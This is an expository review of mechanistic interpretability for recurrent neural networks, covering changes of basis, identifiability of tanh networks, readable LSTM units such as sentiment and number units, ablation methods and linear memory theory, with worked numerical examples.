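# Finding interpretable bases in the hidden states of recurrent neural networks

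## Hidden states, changes of basis, and the two jobs of memory

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time. At each step it computes a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from the current input and the previous hidden state, so whatever it remembers of the past is stored in that vector. The entries of the vector, called units, often have no meaning that a person can recognize. Researchers look for an interpretable basis, which gives other coordinates for the same vector in which each number has a role that a person can state, such as holding the input from three steps ago or receiving the difference of two stored inputs. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does through its internal computations.

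The standard small case is the Elman network, or simple recurrent network, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace to work by Elman in 1990:

h(t) = tanh(W_hh h(t−1) + W_uh u(t))

y(t) = W_r h(t)

The input at step t is u(t), the hidden state is h(t) and the output is y(t). Training sets the three weight matrices. The entry of W_hh in row i and column j is how strongly the old value of unit j affects the new value of unit i. The function tanh acts on each entry separately, leaving small numbers almost unchanged and squashing large ones into the range from −1 to 1. Dropping tanh gives the linear version, h(t) = W_hh h(t−1) + W_uh u(t), which is much easier to analyse.

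### The same vector in other coordinates

Suppose a network with two units has the hidden state (7, 5). Reading this as "unit 1 is at 7, unit 2 is at 5" uses the standard basis, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any two vectors that do not lie on the same line through the origin also form a basis. With ψ₁ = (2, 1) and ψ₂ = (1, 1), the same hidden state is 2ψ₁ + 3ψ₂, so its coordinates are 2 and 3. The coordinates after a change of basis are called latent units.

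Getting the 2 and the 3 out of (7, 5) requires the dual basis, a set of row vectors that each extract one coordinate. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann, 2023) defines it in the usual way, so that each row gives 1 on its own basis vector and 0 on all the others. In the example, the rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 2), which give 7 − 5 = 2 and −7 + 10 = 3. They are the rows of Ψ⁻¹, where Ψ is the matrix with columns ψ₁ and ψ₂.

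The dot product of the state with the basis vector itself gives the right coefficient only if the basis is orthonormal, meaning that its vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. For ψ₁, this dot product is 2·7 + 1·5 = 19, but the correct coefficient is 2. Bases that come from trained weights are rarely orthonormal, so the inverse is needed, and Karuvally and colleagues warn that small errors in computing the dual can be enough to hide an interpretable structure.

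### Why the units of a linear network have no special standing

Repeat copy is a memory task in which a network receives s input vectors, one per step, then only zeros, and must output the s vectors in order, repeatedly. Karuvally and colleagues used eight vectors of eight entries each, every entry −1 or 1. The smallest useful version has two inputs, each a single number. A linear network with two units can do it if W_hh has the rows (−1, 3) and (0, 1), W_uh is the column (1, 1), and W_r is the row (−1, 2). In this example, the hidden state starts at zero and the inputs are 2, then 3.

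| Step | Input | Units | Coordinates along ψ₁, ψ₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | (7, 5) | (2, 3) | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | (8, 5) | (3, 2) | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | (7, 5) | (2, 3) | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | (8, 5) | (3, 2) | 2 |

The network's outputs are correct, but the values of its individual units don't reveal how it produces them. After inputs a and b, unit 2 stays at a + b, while unit 1 alternates between 2a + b and a + 2b. The components along ψ₁ and ψ₂ show that the network stores the two inputs and swaps them at every step.

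Any invertible matrix T defines new coordinates h′ = Th for the hidden state. In these coordinates, the network has recurrent weights T W_hh T⁻¹, input weights T W_uh and readout W_r T⁻¹. Its output is the same for every input sequence because each T⁻¹ cancels with an adjacent T. Changing W_hh to T W_hh T⁻¹ is called a similarity transformation. With T = Ψ⁻¹, it turns the hard-to-interpret matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (0, 1) into one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps the two coordinates. The input and readout then both connect only to the second coordinate.

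Any invertible T would have worked, so a linear network with 128 units has an exact copy for every invertible 128-by-128 matrix, and no test on inputs and outputs can tell these copies apart. *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* restates the converse from classical control theory, that two linear systems of the same size with identical behaviour differ by some such T, except in degenerate cases where the input cannot reach part of the state or part of the state never affects the output. The units of a linear network are therefore one of infinitely many equivalent sets of coordinates, and there is no reason to prefer them when looking for an interpretable basis.

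### What tanh takes away

Restoring the tanh removes most of this freedom. For the rewritten network to have the same form as the old one, applying tanh and then T must give the same result as applying T and then tanh. A 45-degree rotation fails this condition. For the state (2, 0), applying tanh and then rotating gives roughly (0.68, 0.68), but rotating and then applying tanh gives roughly (0.89, 0.89).

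Reordering the units of a tanh network, along with their weights, leaves its outputs unchanged because tanh treats all units alike. Flipping a unit's sign also leaves them unchanged, since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), provided the signs of all weights into and out of that unit flip as well. Albertini and Sontag (1993) proved in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* that, outside exceptional cases, two networks of this type that produce the same outputs for every input sequence have the same number of units, n, and the same weights up to reordering and sign flips. That leaves 2ⁿ·n! possibilities, or eight for a network with two units, which differ only in the order and signs of the units.

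The source of the rigidity is visible in a single unit with input weight b and output weight c, which responds to an input μ with c·tanh(bμ). Suppose another unit, with weights b′ and c′, responds identically to every μ. Comparing slopes at zero gives cb = c′b′, and comparing third derivatives there gives cb³ = c′b′³. Unless cb is zero, dividing the second equation by the first gives b² = b′², so the units can differ only by a change of sign in both weights. A linear unit's third derivative is zero, so only the first equation constrains its weights, and a unit with b = 1 and c = 2 behaves exactly like one with b = 2 and c = 1.

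The theorem requires both networks to start from the zero state and have no bias terms. The activation function must be odd and smooth, with a nonzero slope and infinitely many nonzero derivatives at zero, and its slope must approach zero for large inputs. Tanh meets these requirements. Every unit needs at least one nonzero input weight and one nonzero output weight, and no two units may have input weights that are equal or exactly opposite. The repeat-copy network breaks this last rule because its input weights are 1 and 1. The inputs must also be able to drive the state in every direction once tanh is removed. Weights that violate any of these conditions form a set of measure zero. A companion paper, *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, extends the result to networks that start from any initial state, provided that different initial states can be told apart by their outputs.

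This result is weaker for trained networks than it sounds, because the theorem requires exact agreement on all inputs. Two networks that both score 99% on repeat copy agree only roughly, and only on the task's inputs. The argument also relies on the curvature of tanh, which is tiny near zero (tanh(0.1) is 0.0997). If a network's activations stay small, the network is close to linear, and a moderate change of basis will barely alter what it does.

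### A privileged basis is not yet a readable one

Interpretability researchers say that an elementwise nonlinearity gives a network a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term for a basis whose directions the architecture makes special in a way that encourages features (the properties of the input that a network represents) to line up with them, though it notes that they often do not. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) explains geometrically that elementwise tanh breaks the rotational symmetry of the space, after which activations may cluster along the unit directions, avoid them, or show no relation to them.

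*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) separates the two issues in trained networks without recurrence. The paper reports that inserting a random rotation before a layer's nonlinearity damaged performance about as much as leaving the layers untrained, so the unit directions mattered to the computation. But networks trained from different random starting weights did not develop matching units, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each unit direction naturally represents a particular concept.

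This is unsurprising given the Elman equations. Both W_hh and W_r form weighted sums over all the units, so the network can use an input spread over fifty units as easily as one held in a single unit. Training rewards correct outputs and doesn't discourage spreading unless a penalty is added. Karuvally and colleagues trained tanh networks with 128 units on repeat copy, and the hidden states after the input phase showed no visible relation to the inputs as long as the states were plotted unit by unit. The uniqueness theorem applies to networks like these if its conditions hold, but their units are still unreadable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) seem right to conclude that the idea that the single unit is the thing to explain is itself a hypothesis and needs evidence.

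Karuvally and colleagues use "privileged basis" in a wider sense, to mean a basis that the learned weights single out, regardless of the architecture. Even a linear network can have one. In the two-unit example, the input arrives along ψ₂ and W_hh maps ψ₂ to ψ₁, so the weights determine both directions. A change of coordinates changes the entries of those vectors but not their role in the computation.

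### How long and how rhythmically a network remembers

Every similarity transformation preserves some properties of W_hh, the most useful of which are its eigenvalues. One step of the linear network multiplies activity along an eigenvector v by its eigenvalue λ, so k steps multiply it by λᵏ. If the magnitude of λ is 0.9, about half a percent of the activity is left after fifty steps, which makes that direction useless for long storage. At magnitude 1, the activity persists indefinitely. Above 1, it grows without bound in a linear network, but tanh confines every unit to between −1 and 1, and Karuvally and colleagues found that trained networks can sustain stable cycles with eigenvalues well above 1. Their networks with larger eigenvalues usually kept repeating correctly for longer.

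Eigenvalues can also be complex, with an angle as well as a magnitude. A pair at angles ±θ describes a plane in which the state rotates by θ at each step, returning to its starting direction after 360°/θ steps. For example, an angle of 45° gives a cycle of eight steps. Repeat copy with s inputs needs a cycle of s steps, so every eigenvalue of a linear solution that stores each entry separately satisfies λˢ = 1. For eight vectors of eight entries, the solution has 64 eigenvalues on the unit circle, in eight clusters of eight, spaced 45° apart.

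Eigenvalues do not show which items a hidden state stores. The two-unit network has eigenvalues 1 and −1, with eigenvectors (3, 2) and (1, 0). In this eigenbasis, the state after inputs a and b has coordinates (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2. The first coordinate stays constant and the second flips its sign at each step, but each combines both inputs. A basis that simplifies the dynamics can therefore be quite different from one that displays the stored items.

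### Storage and composition

Repeat copy belongs to a family of tasks, defined by Karuvally and colleagues, in which each output after the first s inputs is a fixed function f of the previous s values. A network that solves such a task has two jobs: keeping the last s values distinct and in order, and producing the next one.

The natural arrangement is a shift register, a chain of slots in which every item moves one place at each step. Each slot, called a variable memory in the 2023 work, is a group of directions that holds one input vector. With eight slots, the contents of slot 8 move to slot 7, those of slot 7 to slot 6, and so on down to slot 1. These transfers are storage because they leave the values unchanged. Slot 8 meanwhile receives the result of applying f to everything stored, which is composition. In repeat copy, the composition is trivial because f only selects the oldest item,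 in slot 1, and returns it to slot 8.

A less trivial f shows why the distinction deserves its own name. Suppose the two-slot network holds 2 and 3, and each new value is the latest minus the one before. The sequence continues 1, −2, −3, −1 and then returns to 2, 3, so it repeats every six steps, and the eigenvalues are at plus and minus 60 degrees. In slot coordinates, the rows of the recurrent matrix, which is the interaction matrix Φ, change from (0, 1) and (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Only the composition row changes, and the storage row stays the same. In the standard basis, the same edit changes the rows from (−1, 3) and (0, 1) to (−4, 7) and (−3, 5). Every weight is different, so a reader comparing the two networks unit by unit could not see that half of the mechanism is the same.

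All this assumes that the hidden state has enough dimensions. A linear network needs 64 to keep eight arbitrary vectors of eight entries apart, and a network with fewer may use superposition. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) describes this as storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which causes interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) covers the recurrent case, temporal superposition. Karuvally and colleagues call storing more features than dimensions "bottleneck superposition". They also use "superposition" alone for the ordinary sum of several slots in one hidden state, which a dual basis can separate without loss.

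## Reading single units as they stand, from 1990 to today

The most direct way to read a hidden state is to record the value of one unit in the standard basis while the network processes a sequence, and look for something in the input that the value follows. There were early reasons to doubt that this would work well. As Barez and colleagues recount, Hinton and others discussed in 1986 how a network can spread a concept over many units, though Hinton also showed that year that trained units can encode readable features. In 1991, Elman analysed his simple recurrent network by applying principal component analysis to the hidden states, rather than reading single units, and following the states' path as the network read a sentence word by word.

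Principal component analysis replaces the units with new axes. The first axis is the direction in which the recorded states vary most, and each later axis captures the most remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. This reveals patterns spread over many units, but an axis of large variation need not represent a single variable. In the two-unit repeat-copy network, the state after inputs a and b alternates between (2a + b, a + b) and (a + 2b, a + b). If a and b vary independently around zero by the same amount, the first principal component accounts for 98% of the variance. Its value is about 2.2a + 1.4b on one step and 1.4a + 2.2b on the next, so it mixes the two inputs as much as the units did.

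### Cells for quotation marks, line length and sentiment

Single units turned out to be more readable in a later architecture, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Each LSTM unit has a memory cell c as well as an output h:

c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · g

h(t) = o · tanh(c(t))

The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous outputs. The candidate g is a possible new value for the cell. If f is near 1 and i is near 0, the cell keeps its current value, so a single unit can store information. Each unit has its own gates, so rotating the cell state would break these equations, much as it breaks an elementwise tanh.

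Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code, and examined individual cells. One cell started each line at a high value and decayed slowly until the next newline, so it worked as a line-length counter. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments or inside the parentheses after an "if", and the activation of another increased with the indentation of the code. Training passed error signals back through at most 100 characters, yet a quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. Karpathy, Johnson and Li guess that such cells form on short quotations and then generalize to longer ones.

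The forget-gate values supported the idea that cells act as long-term stores. Karpathy and colleagues found several cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and none whose forget gates were consistently near zero. But they chose the readable cells by inspection, which shows that such cells exist and gives little evidence of how common they are. Inspection also doesn't show whether the network depends on these cells, since a cell can track quotation marks without having much effect on the output.

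Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever describe the best-known single unit in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then used the final cell states to train a simple classifier that separates positive from negative reviews, with a penalty that favours using few units, and noticed that one unit contributed far more than the rest. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096.

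The small gap shows that the other units add little about sentiment once the sentiment unit is available. Radford and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that this one unit holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment, because the other units might still carry a redundant copy. Training a classifier without the sentiment unit would show whether they do. In a more telling experiment, they fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated text, and the network produced mostly positive or mostly negative reviews, although some of the negative ones contained positive sentences.

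### Number units and a syntax unit

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) moved from interpreting individual cells to describing a small circuit. They took an existing word-level LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia, and tested it on subject-verb agreement. In "the boy near the cars greets", the network has to retain the singular number of "boy" after reading the plural "cars". It passes if it gives "greets" a higher probability than "greet".

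They ablated each of the 1,300 units in turn, fixing its activation at zero and rerunning the test. In the hard cases, where the intervening noun differs in number from the subject, only ablating unit 776 or unit 988 consistently reduced accuracy to around chance, which is 50%. The percentages below are accuracies.

| Material between subject and verb | Subject | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
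|---|---|---|---|---|
| "near the car" | plural | 92.0 | 48.0 | loss under 10% |
| "near the cars" | singular | 87.2 | loss under 10% | 54.2 |
| "near the car kindly" | plural | 99.2 | 63.7 | loss under 10% |
| "near the cars kindly" | singular | 91.2 | loss under 10% | 54.0 |
| "openly and deliberately" | plural | 99.3 | 79.2 | loss under 10% |
| "openly and deliberately" | singular | 98.7 | loss under 10% | 82 |

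Removing unit 776 hurts performance only on plural subjects, and removing unit 988 hurts it only on singular ones. Such selective damage is hard to attribute to a general disturbance of the network. The gates' behavior is also consistent with each unit storing the subject's number. Unit 988 opens its input gate for a singular subject, then mostly closes it and keeps its forget gate high until the verb, so the intervening noun can't overwrite the cell. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

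These gates need a signal that the verb is still to come. To look for it, Lakretz and colleagues fitted a linear regression from all the units to syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at a given word. The regression accounted for 85% of the variance in held-out sentences, and a small set of units had unusually large weights. Ablating these units together reduced accuracy on most of the tasks with an intervening noun by more than ablating random sets of the same size did.

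Only one of these "syntax units", number 1150, was easy to interpret. Its activation rises from the subject to the verb and drops right afterwards, even if a relative clause with its own verb comes between them. Its connections to the number units are among the strongest those units receive, positive into their forget gates and negative into their input gates. When active, unit 1150 therefore pushes both number units to keep their contents and block new input.

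The number units store a value, and a third unit controls how long they hold it. In the linear shift register, by contrast, fixed weights move every item at every step. The evidence is strong because the ablations, the gate activity and the learned weights all support the same account, when they could easily have disagreed. Lakretz and colleagues also replicated the key findings in networks trained with other settings and other random starting weights.

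The network also stores number outside the two long-range units. Ablating any single unit left performance intact on easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". A linear classifier could read the subject's number from the remaining units until the second noun arrived, when they began encoding that noun's number instead. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such short-range units, and ablating all ten did impair performance on the easy sentences. They also found that the long-range units almost always encoded the correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb, possibly because the short-range units had outweighed them.

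### Integrator and controller units

Lakretz and colleagues searched for units that encoded a chosen grammatical variable. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, used the same network but measured how long earlier words affect each unit, regardless of what those words mean. They chose 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* with two parts joined by ", and". The network processed the second part once after its original first part and again after 30 unrelated openings. Because the words in the second part are identical each time, any difference in a unit's activity there must come from the opening. A unit's timescale is the number of words before that difference falls by half.

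Of the 635 second-layer units that could be measured, about 70% had a timescale under three words and only about 13% had one over seven. The syntax unit had a timescale of about seven words. The two number units had timescales of only about three, even though they carry number over long distances, probably because the text after ", and" often has its own subject, which resets them. Timescale therefore depends partly on where in the sentence it is measured, and Chien and colleagues found that most units' timescales dropped to near zero when a full stop replaced the conjunction.

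They then divided the slower units by their outgoing connections:

- **Controller units.** They kept the 258 strongest weights from units to the input and forget gates of other units and treated these as the links of a network. Inside it they looked for the most tightly connected core, the largest group in which every member has at least k links to other members. The highest k that gave such a group was 5, and the group contained nine units, many of them with medium or long timescales.
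- **Integrator units.** They drew a two-dimensional map in which units with similar outgoing weights lie close together. The controllers lay around the edge. Ten units with long timescales lay near the centre, so their outgoing weights were close to the average pattern.

Removing the controllers lowered the probability of the correct next word more than removing the same number of random units did. Removing the integrators did less damage than random removal over all words, but more on the last word of a sentence, where long context should matter most. This last-word effect is weak, about a third of a standard deviation across batches of text (p = 0.017).

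These labels don't carry over reliably to other networks. In a character-level LSTM, Chien and colleagues found a controller core but no central group of integrators. In a smaller word-level LSTM with 100 units per layer, they found integrators again, but no link between long timescales and strong connections. A gated recurrent unit network (GRU), a relative of the LSTM with fewer gates, had neither the link nor the integrators, though it was also a much worse language model. In all of these networks, only a small minority of units had long timescales. "Integrator" is also a less informative label than "singular unit", because it describes how long a unit remembers but not what it remembers.

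### When a unit lines up with one variable

In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) explain exactly, for a simple case, why a network sometimes gives a variable its own unit and sometimes mixes several variables in each unit. Their network is a linear autoencoder that encodes several variables in a larger number of units and must recover them perfectly. The units' activities can't be negative. Among the codes that meet these conditions, the network uses the one with the lowest energy, defined as the average squared activity plus a multiple of the squared weights.

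Whether separate or mixed units have lower mean squared activity depends on the biases needed to keep them nonnegative. Suppose two uncorrelated variables s₁ and s₂ each range from −1 to 1 with mean zero. The variable parts of the activity contribute the same amount whether the units are mixed or separate, so only the squared biases need comparing. A unit that carries s₁ alone needs a bias of 1, and so does a unit for s₂, so their squared biases add up to 1² + 1² = 2. A mixed unit has activity s₁ + s₂ + b. If both variables can be −1 at the same moment, b must be 2, which gives a squared bias of 4, so separate units have lower activity. If the sum never falls below −1.2, a bias of 1.2 is enough, which gives a squared bias of 1.44, so the mixed unit has lower activity.

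The full theorem makes this comparison for every weighting of the variables and corrects for correlations between them. If separate units do better in every comparison, the best code gives each unit at most one variable. If they do worse in even one, the best code mixes variables in at least some units. Even when the variables aren't statistically independent, separate units are optimal if the extreme values of each variable occur in every combination with those of the others, so that the data reach all the corners of a rectangle. In one test, Dorrell and colleagues removed a single data point from a corner, and the optimal code changed from separate to mixed.

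The result roughly held in nonlinear networks, where no theorem applies. In one task, a network received an image with one lit pixel and had to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. With nonnegative units and energy penalties, separate hidden units encoded the two variables. The units mixed the variables when the training data lacked the corner combinations of region and position, but far less when it lacked combinations along the diagonal. Without the nonnegativity constraint and energy penalties, the variables didn't separate at all. Dorrell and colleagues report that their conditions also predict separation in recurrent networks.

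In the linear case, an energy penalty without nonnegativity would not favor separate codes over mixed ones, because rotating the activity vector changes neither the sum of its squares nor the sum of the squared weights. This fits the unreadable tanh units that Karuvally and colleagues found on repeat copy, since tanh units take both signs and giving each stored number its own unit saves no energy. LSTM outputs also take both signs, so the theory doesn't explain the units that track grammatical number. A likelier explanation is that LSTM gates open and close unit by unit, which makes a value easier to protect from the next noun if it has its own cell.

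### Sokoban channels and kick neurons

Two 2025 studies took the standard basis much further. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. Because the network is convolutional, its hidden state is a stack of grids called channels, and the same small set of weights, called a kernel, applies at every position in a grid. It is therefore natural to read a whole channel rather than one of its units.

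Certain channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels, hold the moves the network is going to make. The kernels between them encode how each move changes position, so applying a kernel lengthens a stored plan. Plans grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. At an obstacle the network writes a negative value, and the same kernels carry it back along the plan, erasing the last few steps so that another route can take over. In the terms used for repeat copy, the channels are the storage and the kernels compute what comes next. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as partial, but it goes further than a catalogue of interesting cells by showing how readable coordinates implement a recognizable algorithm.

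Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, worked with an Elman-type network that uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, instead of tanh. A hidden Markov model is a process that jumps at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the visible outputs. The network received only random noise as input and had to produce sequences with the same statistics as such a model. In the simplest case, the model had two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step.

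With the noise turned off, the trained network had only one resting point, rather than one for each state. With the noise on, its activity circled between two slow regions, one for each state, and crossed quickly from one to the other. Torre and colleagues found that six of the 150 units started the crossings, three for each direction, and called them kick neurons. While the network stays in a slow region, the summed input to a kick neuron is far below zero, so ReLU keeps the neuron silent. As the network drifts towards the edge of the region, the sum approaches zero, and a small push from the noise can then switch the neuron on.

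The pushes come from two larger groups, comprising about 70 units, which accumulate the noise. Each group excites one set of kick neurons and inhibits the other. Torre and colleagues tested this account by lowering and raising activity. Silencing the kick neurons, or cutting off the noise that reached them through the larger groups, trapped the network in its current region. Doubling either the kick neurons' activity or this noise made the network overshoot the other region. The same manipulations on units outside these groups left the switching intact.

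So six units have a role that a person can describe, but only as part of a circuit whose slower half is spread over dozens of units. The target processes were also simple, with symmetric transitions and at most three kinds of output.

### What ablation proves about a unit

If ablating a unit changes the output, the network was using that unit on those inputs. An unchanged output shows little, because other units may hold the same information. Anyone who tested agreement only on short sentences, ablating one unit at a time, would have wrongly concluded that this LSTM doesn't store grammatical number anywhere.

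A drop in performance must also be compared with a suitable control. Lakretz and colleagues compared their groups of units with 1,000 random groups of the same size, which rules out the possibility that removing any ten units would do as much harm. Random groups are a weaker comparison for the controller units, which Chien and colleagues selected for their strong outgoing weights. Removing strongly connected units is likely to hurt performance more than removing average ones, whatever the units do. Comparing the controller units with others of matched connection strength would better test whether they act as controllers.

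The replacement value also matters. Setting a unit to zero is harmless if the unit is often at zero, but otherwise it may put the network in a state it never normally enters. Zero seems a reasonable choice for the number units, since each opens its input gate only for its own number and should otherwise stay near zero. Setting a unit to several values is more informative than deleting it, because a claim about the unit's role can then be tested against the direction of each change. Claims about the sentiment unit and the kick neurons both passed this kind of test.

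None of this helps if a single unit is the wrong thing to remove. The two-unit repeat-copy network holds the inputs 2 and 3 as the state (7, 5). Setting unit 2 to zero gives (7, 0), which is 7 and −7 in slot coordinates. Setting unit 1 to zero gives (0, 5), which is −5 and 10. Either ablation ruins both stored items, so an experimenter would correctly conclude that both units are necessary but learn nothing about what either one stores. To erase the 3 and keep the 2, the experimenter would have to move the state from (7, 5) to (4, 2), which changes both units.

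## Coordinates taken from linear dynamics, 2004 to 2020

When a network stores items along directions that span many units, researchers can look for those directions in the recurrent weights, which determine where each item goes next. Before the variable-memory basis, they did this in two ways. Theorists of short-term memory looked for hidden chains, in which the weights pass each input from one direction to the next. Others looked for fixed points, where a trained network's state stops changing, and used the eigenvectors of the linearized dynamics there as coordinates.

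### One number per dimension

White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004), in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, asked how much of its past a linear network can hold. Their network has N units and receives a single number s(t) at each step:

h(t) = W h(t−1) + v s(t) + z(t)

Here W is the recurrent matrix, v is a fixed input direction of length 1, and z(t) is random noise. The inputs s(t) are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1. For each delay k, the best linear readout estimates s(t−k) from the current state. The memory function m(k) is the average product of that estimate and the true value. It is 1 for perfect recall and 0 for none.

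An input from k steps ago now lies along p_k = Wᵏv. Without noise, the covariance matrix of the states is C = Σ p_k p_kᵀ, and the best readout gives m(k) = p_kᵀ C⁻¹ p_k. Summing m(k) over all delays gives the trace of C⁻¹C. This product is the N-by-N identity matrix, so the total is N. No single m(k) can exceed 1, so the network can recall at most N past numbers perfectly, one for each dimension. This limit assumes that the inputs have no structure the readout could use. Charles, Yap and Rozell (2013) showed in *Short Term Memory Capacity in Networks via the Restricted Isometry Property* that networks can exceed it when inputs are sparse.

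The total is N for every stable W whose input reaches all dimensions, so it can't distinguish good memories from bad ones. What matters is how the total is spread over the delays and how large the readout weights must be. The simplest good design is a shift register with one unit per slot, but losing one unit breaks the chain. White and colleagues therefore replaced the units with any set of N orthonormal vectors:

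W = g (v₂v₁ᵀ + v₃v₂ᵀ + … + v_N v_(N−1)ᵀ), with v₁ = v

This matrix maps v₁ to g·v₂, v₂ to g·v₃, and so on, and maps v_N to zero. Each of the last N inputs has its own direction, although a single unit may contribute to all of them. The gain g is slightly below 1. Without noise, a much smaller gain would still allow perfect recall, but the readout weights would have to be very large. If g² is 0.9, the weights needed to recall an input from 99 steps ago are about 184 times as large as those needed for the newest one.

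White and colleagues also tried random orthogonal matrices, shrunk slightly so that old inputs fade. These don't keep successive inputs at right angles, and inputs older than N steps interfere with newer ones. With 400 units and very little noise, the memory reached furthest back when each step shrank the state by about 1%. Their approximate theory predicted that such networks would have much less memory than the shift register, but *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) later found that large networks with random codes can match it, using the same kind of least-squares readout. So a network can have nearly the best possible memory without being organized as a chain.

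### Why noise favours chains

Noise enters a recurrent network at every step, and the weights that preserve the signal also preserve the noise. In *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008) used Fisher information to measure how well a linear network retains past inputs despite this noise. The Fisher memory J(k) is the strength of an input from k steps ago relative to the accumulated noise. The larger J(k) is, the more precisely the current state determines that input.

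The result depends on whether W is normal, meaning it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other. Fisher memory summed over all delays is exactly 1 for every normal network, however large, and at most N for any network (summarised in Orhan and Pitkow, 2019, *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics*).

A single unit that feeds back to itself with weight w illustrates why the total is 1. After k steps, the signal's power is w²ᵏ. Noise of variance 1 arrives at every step and builds up to a variance of 1/(1 − w²). Dividing the signal's power by this variance gives J(k) = w²ᵏ(1 − w²), which sums to 1 over all k. A stronger self-connection spreads the same total over a longer period. A normal network behaves like N separate units of this kind, one per eigenvector, with the input's total power of 1 split among them.

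A chain avoids this limit because signal and noise move along together. By the time an input has made k moves, its power is g²ᵏ, and the noise in the same slot comes from only k + 1 steps:

J(k) = g²ᵏ / (1 + g² + g⁴ + … + g²ᵏ)

For a chain of 100 units, the total is about 1.6 if g² is 0.5, 5.2 if g² is 1, and 50.8 if g² is 2. Ganguli's slides for a talk at KITP, a physics institute in Santa Barbara, show that as the number of units N increases, the total levels off for gains below 1, grows like log N at a gain of 1, and grows in proportion to N for gains above 1. An amplifying chain raises the signal above the noise that enters later, and its activity doesn't grow without limit because every input leaves the chain after N steps.

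The amplification is hard to achieve in practice. With g² at 2, the signal at the end of a 100-unit chain is about 800 trillion times as large as at the start, far outside the range of a tanh unit. For saturating units, Ganguli and colleagues lowered the upper limit from N to √N. A network can reach √N by spreading the signal over more and more units, so that none of them saturates.

### A chain that eigenvectors hide

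In *Memory without feedback in a neural network*, Goldman (2009) showed that a recurrent network can store an input by passing activity through a sequence of states, even if its wiring is full of loops. To find the sequence, he used the Schur decomposition:

W = Q U Qᵀ

The columns of Q, called Schur vectors, are orthonormal, and U is triangular, with the eigenvalues of W on its diagonal. The off-diagonal entries measure how strongly one Schur vector drives another. Since U is triangular, these connections all run one way. Some versions put the off-diagonal entries above the diagonal and others below, which only reverses the order of the vectors.

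Consider a network with three units and this recurrent matrix:

| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 | From unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To unit 1 | −4/9 | 2/9 | 5/9 |
| To unit 2 | 5/9 | 2/9 | −4/9 |
| To unit 3 | 2/9 | 8/9 | 2/9 |

Every unit connects to every other and to itself, so the wiring diagram shows no order. The eigenvalues don't show one either. All three are zero, and the only eigenvector direction is (2, −1, 2), which W maps to zero. Someone who knew only the eigenvalues might conclude that the network forgets everything at once.

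The Schur vectors can be found one at a time. The first is the eigenvector of W scaled to length 1, q₃ = (2, −1, 2)/3. The second comes from restricting W to the plane at right angles to q₃, ignoring any activity that W sends out of the plane. The restricted matrix has its own eigenvector, q₂ = (−1, 2, 2)/3. The remaining direction is q₁ = (2, 2, −1)/3. Multiplying by W gives W q₁ = q₂, W q₂ = q₃ and W q₃ = 0. In these coordinates, U has two entries of 1 just below the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so the network is a shift register with three slots.

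Suppose each input enters along (2, 2, −1) and the network receives 4, then 1, then 2. The state is

2·(2, 2, −1) + 1·(−1, 2, 2) + 4·(2, −1, 2) = (11, 2, 8)

The three units have values 11, 2 and 8. Because the three vectors are orthogonal and each has squared length 9, we can recover each input by taking the dot product of the state with that input's vector and dividing by 9. For the newest input, this gives (22 + 4 − 8)/9 = 2. The vectors in a Schur basis are always orthogonal, so when they are scaled to length 1, the dual basis is Qᵀ and we don't need to compute an inverse.

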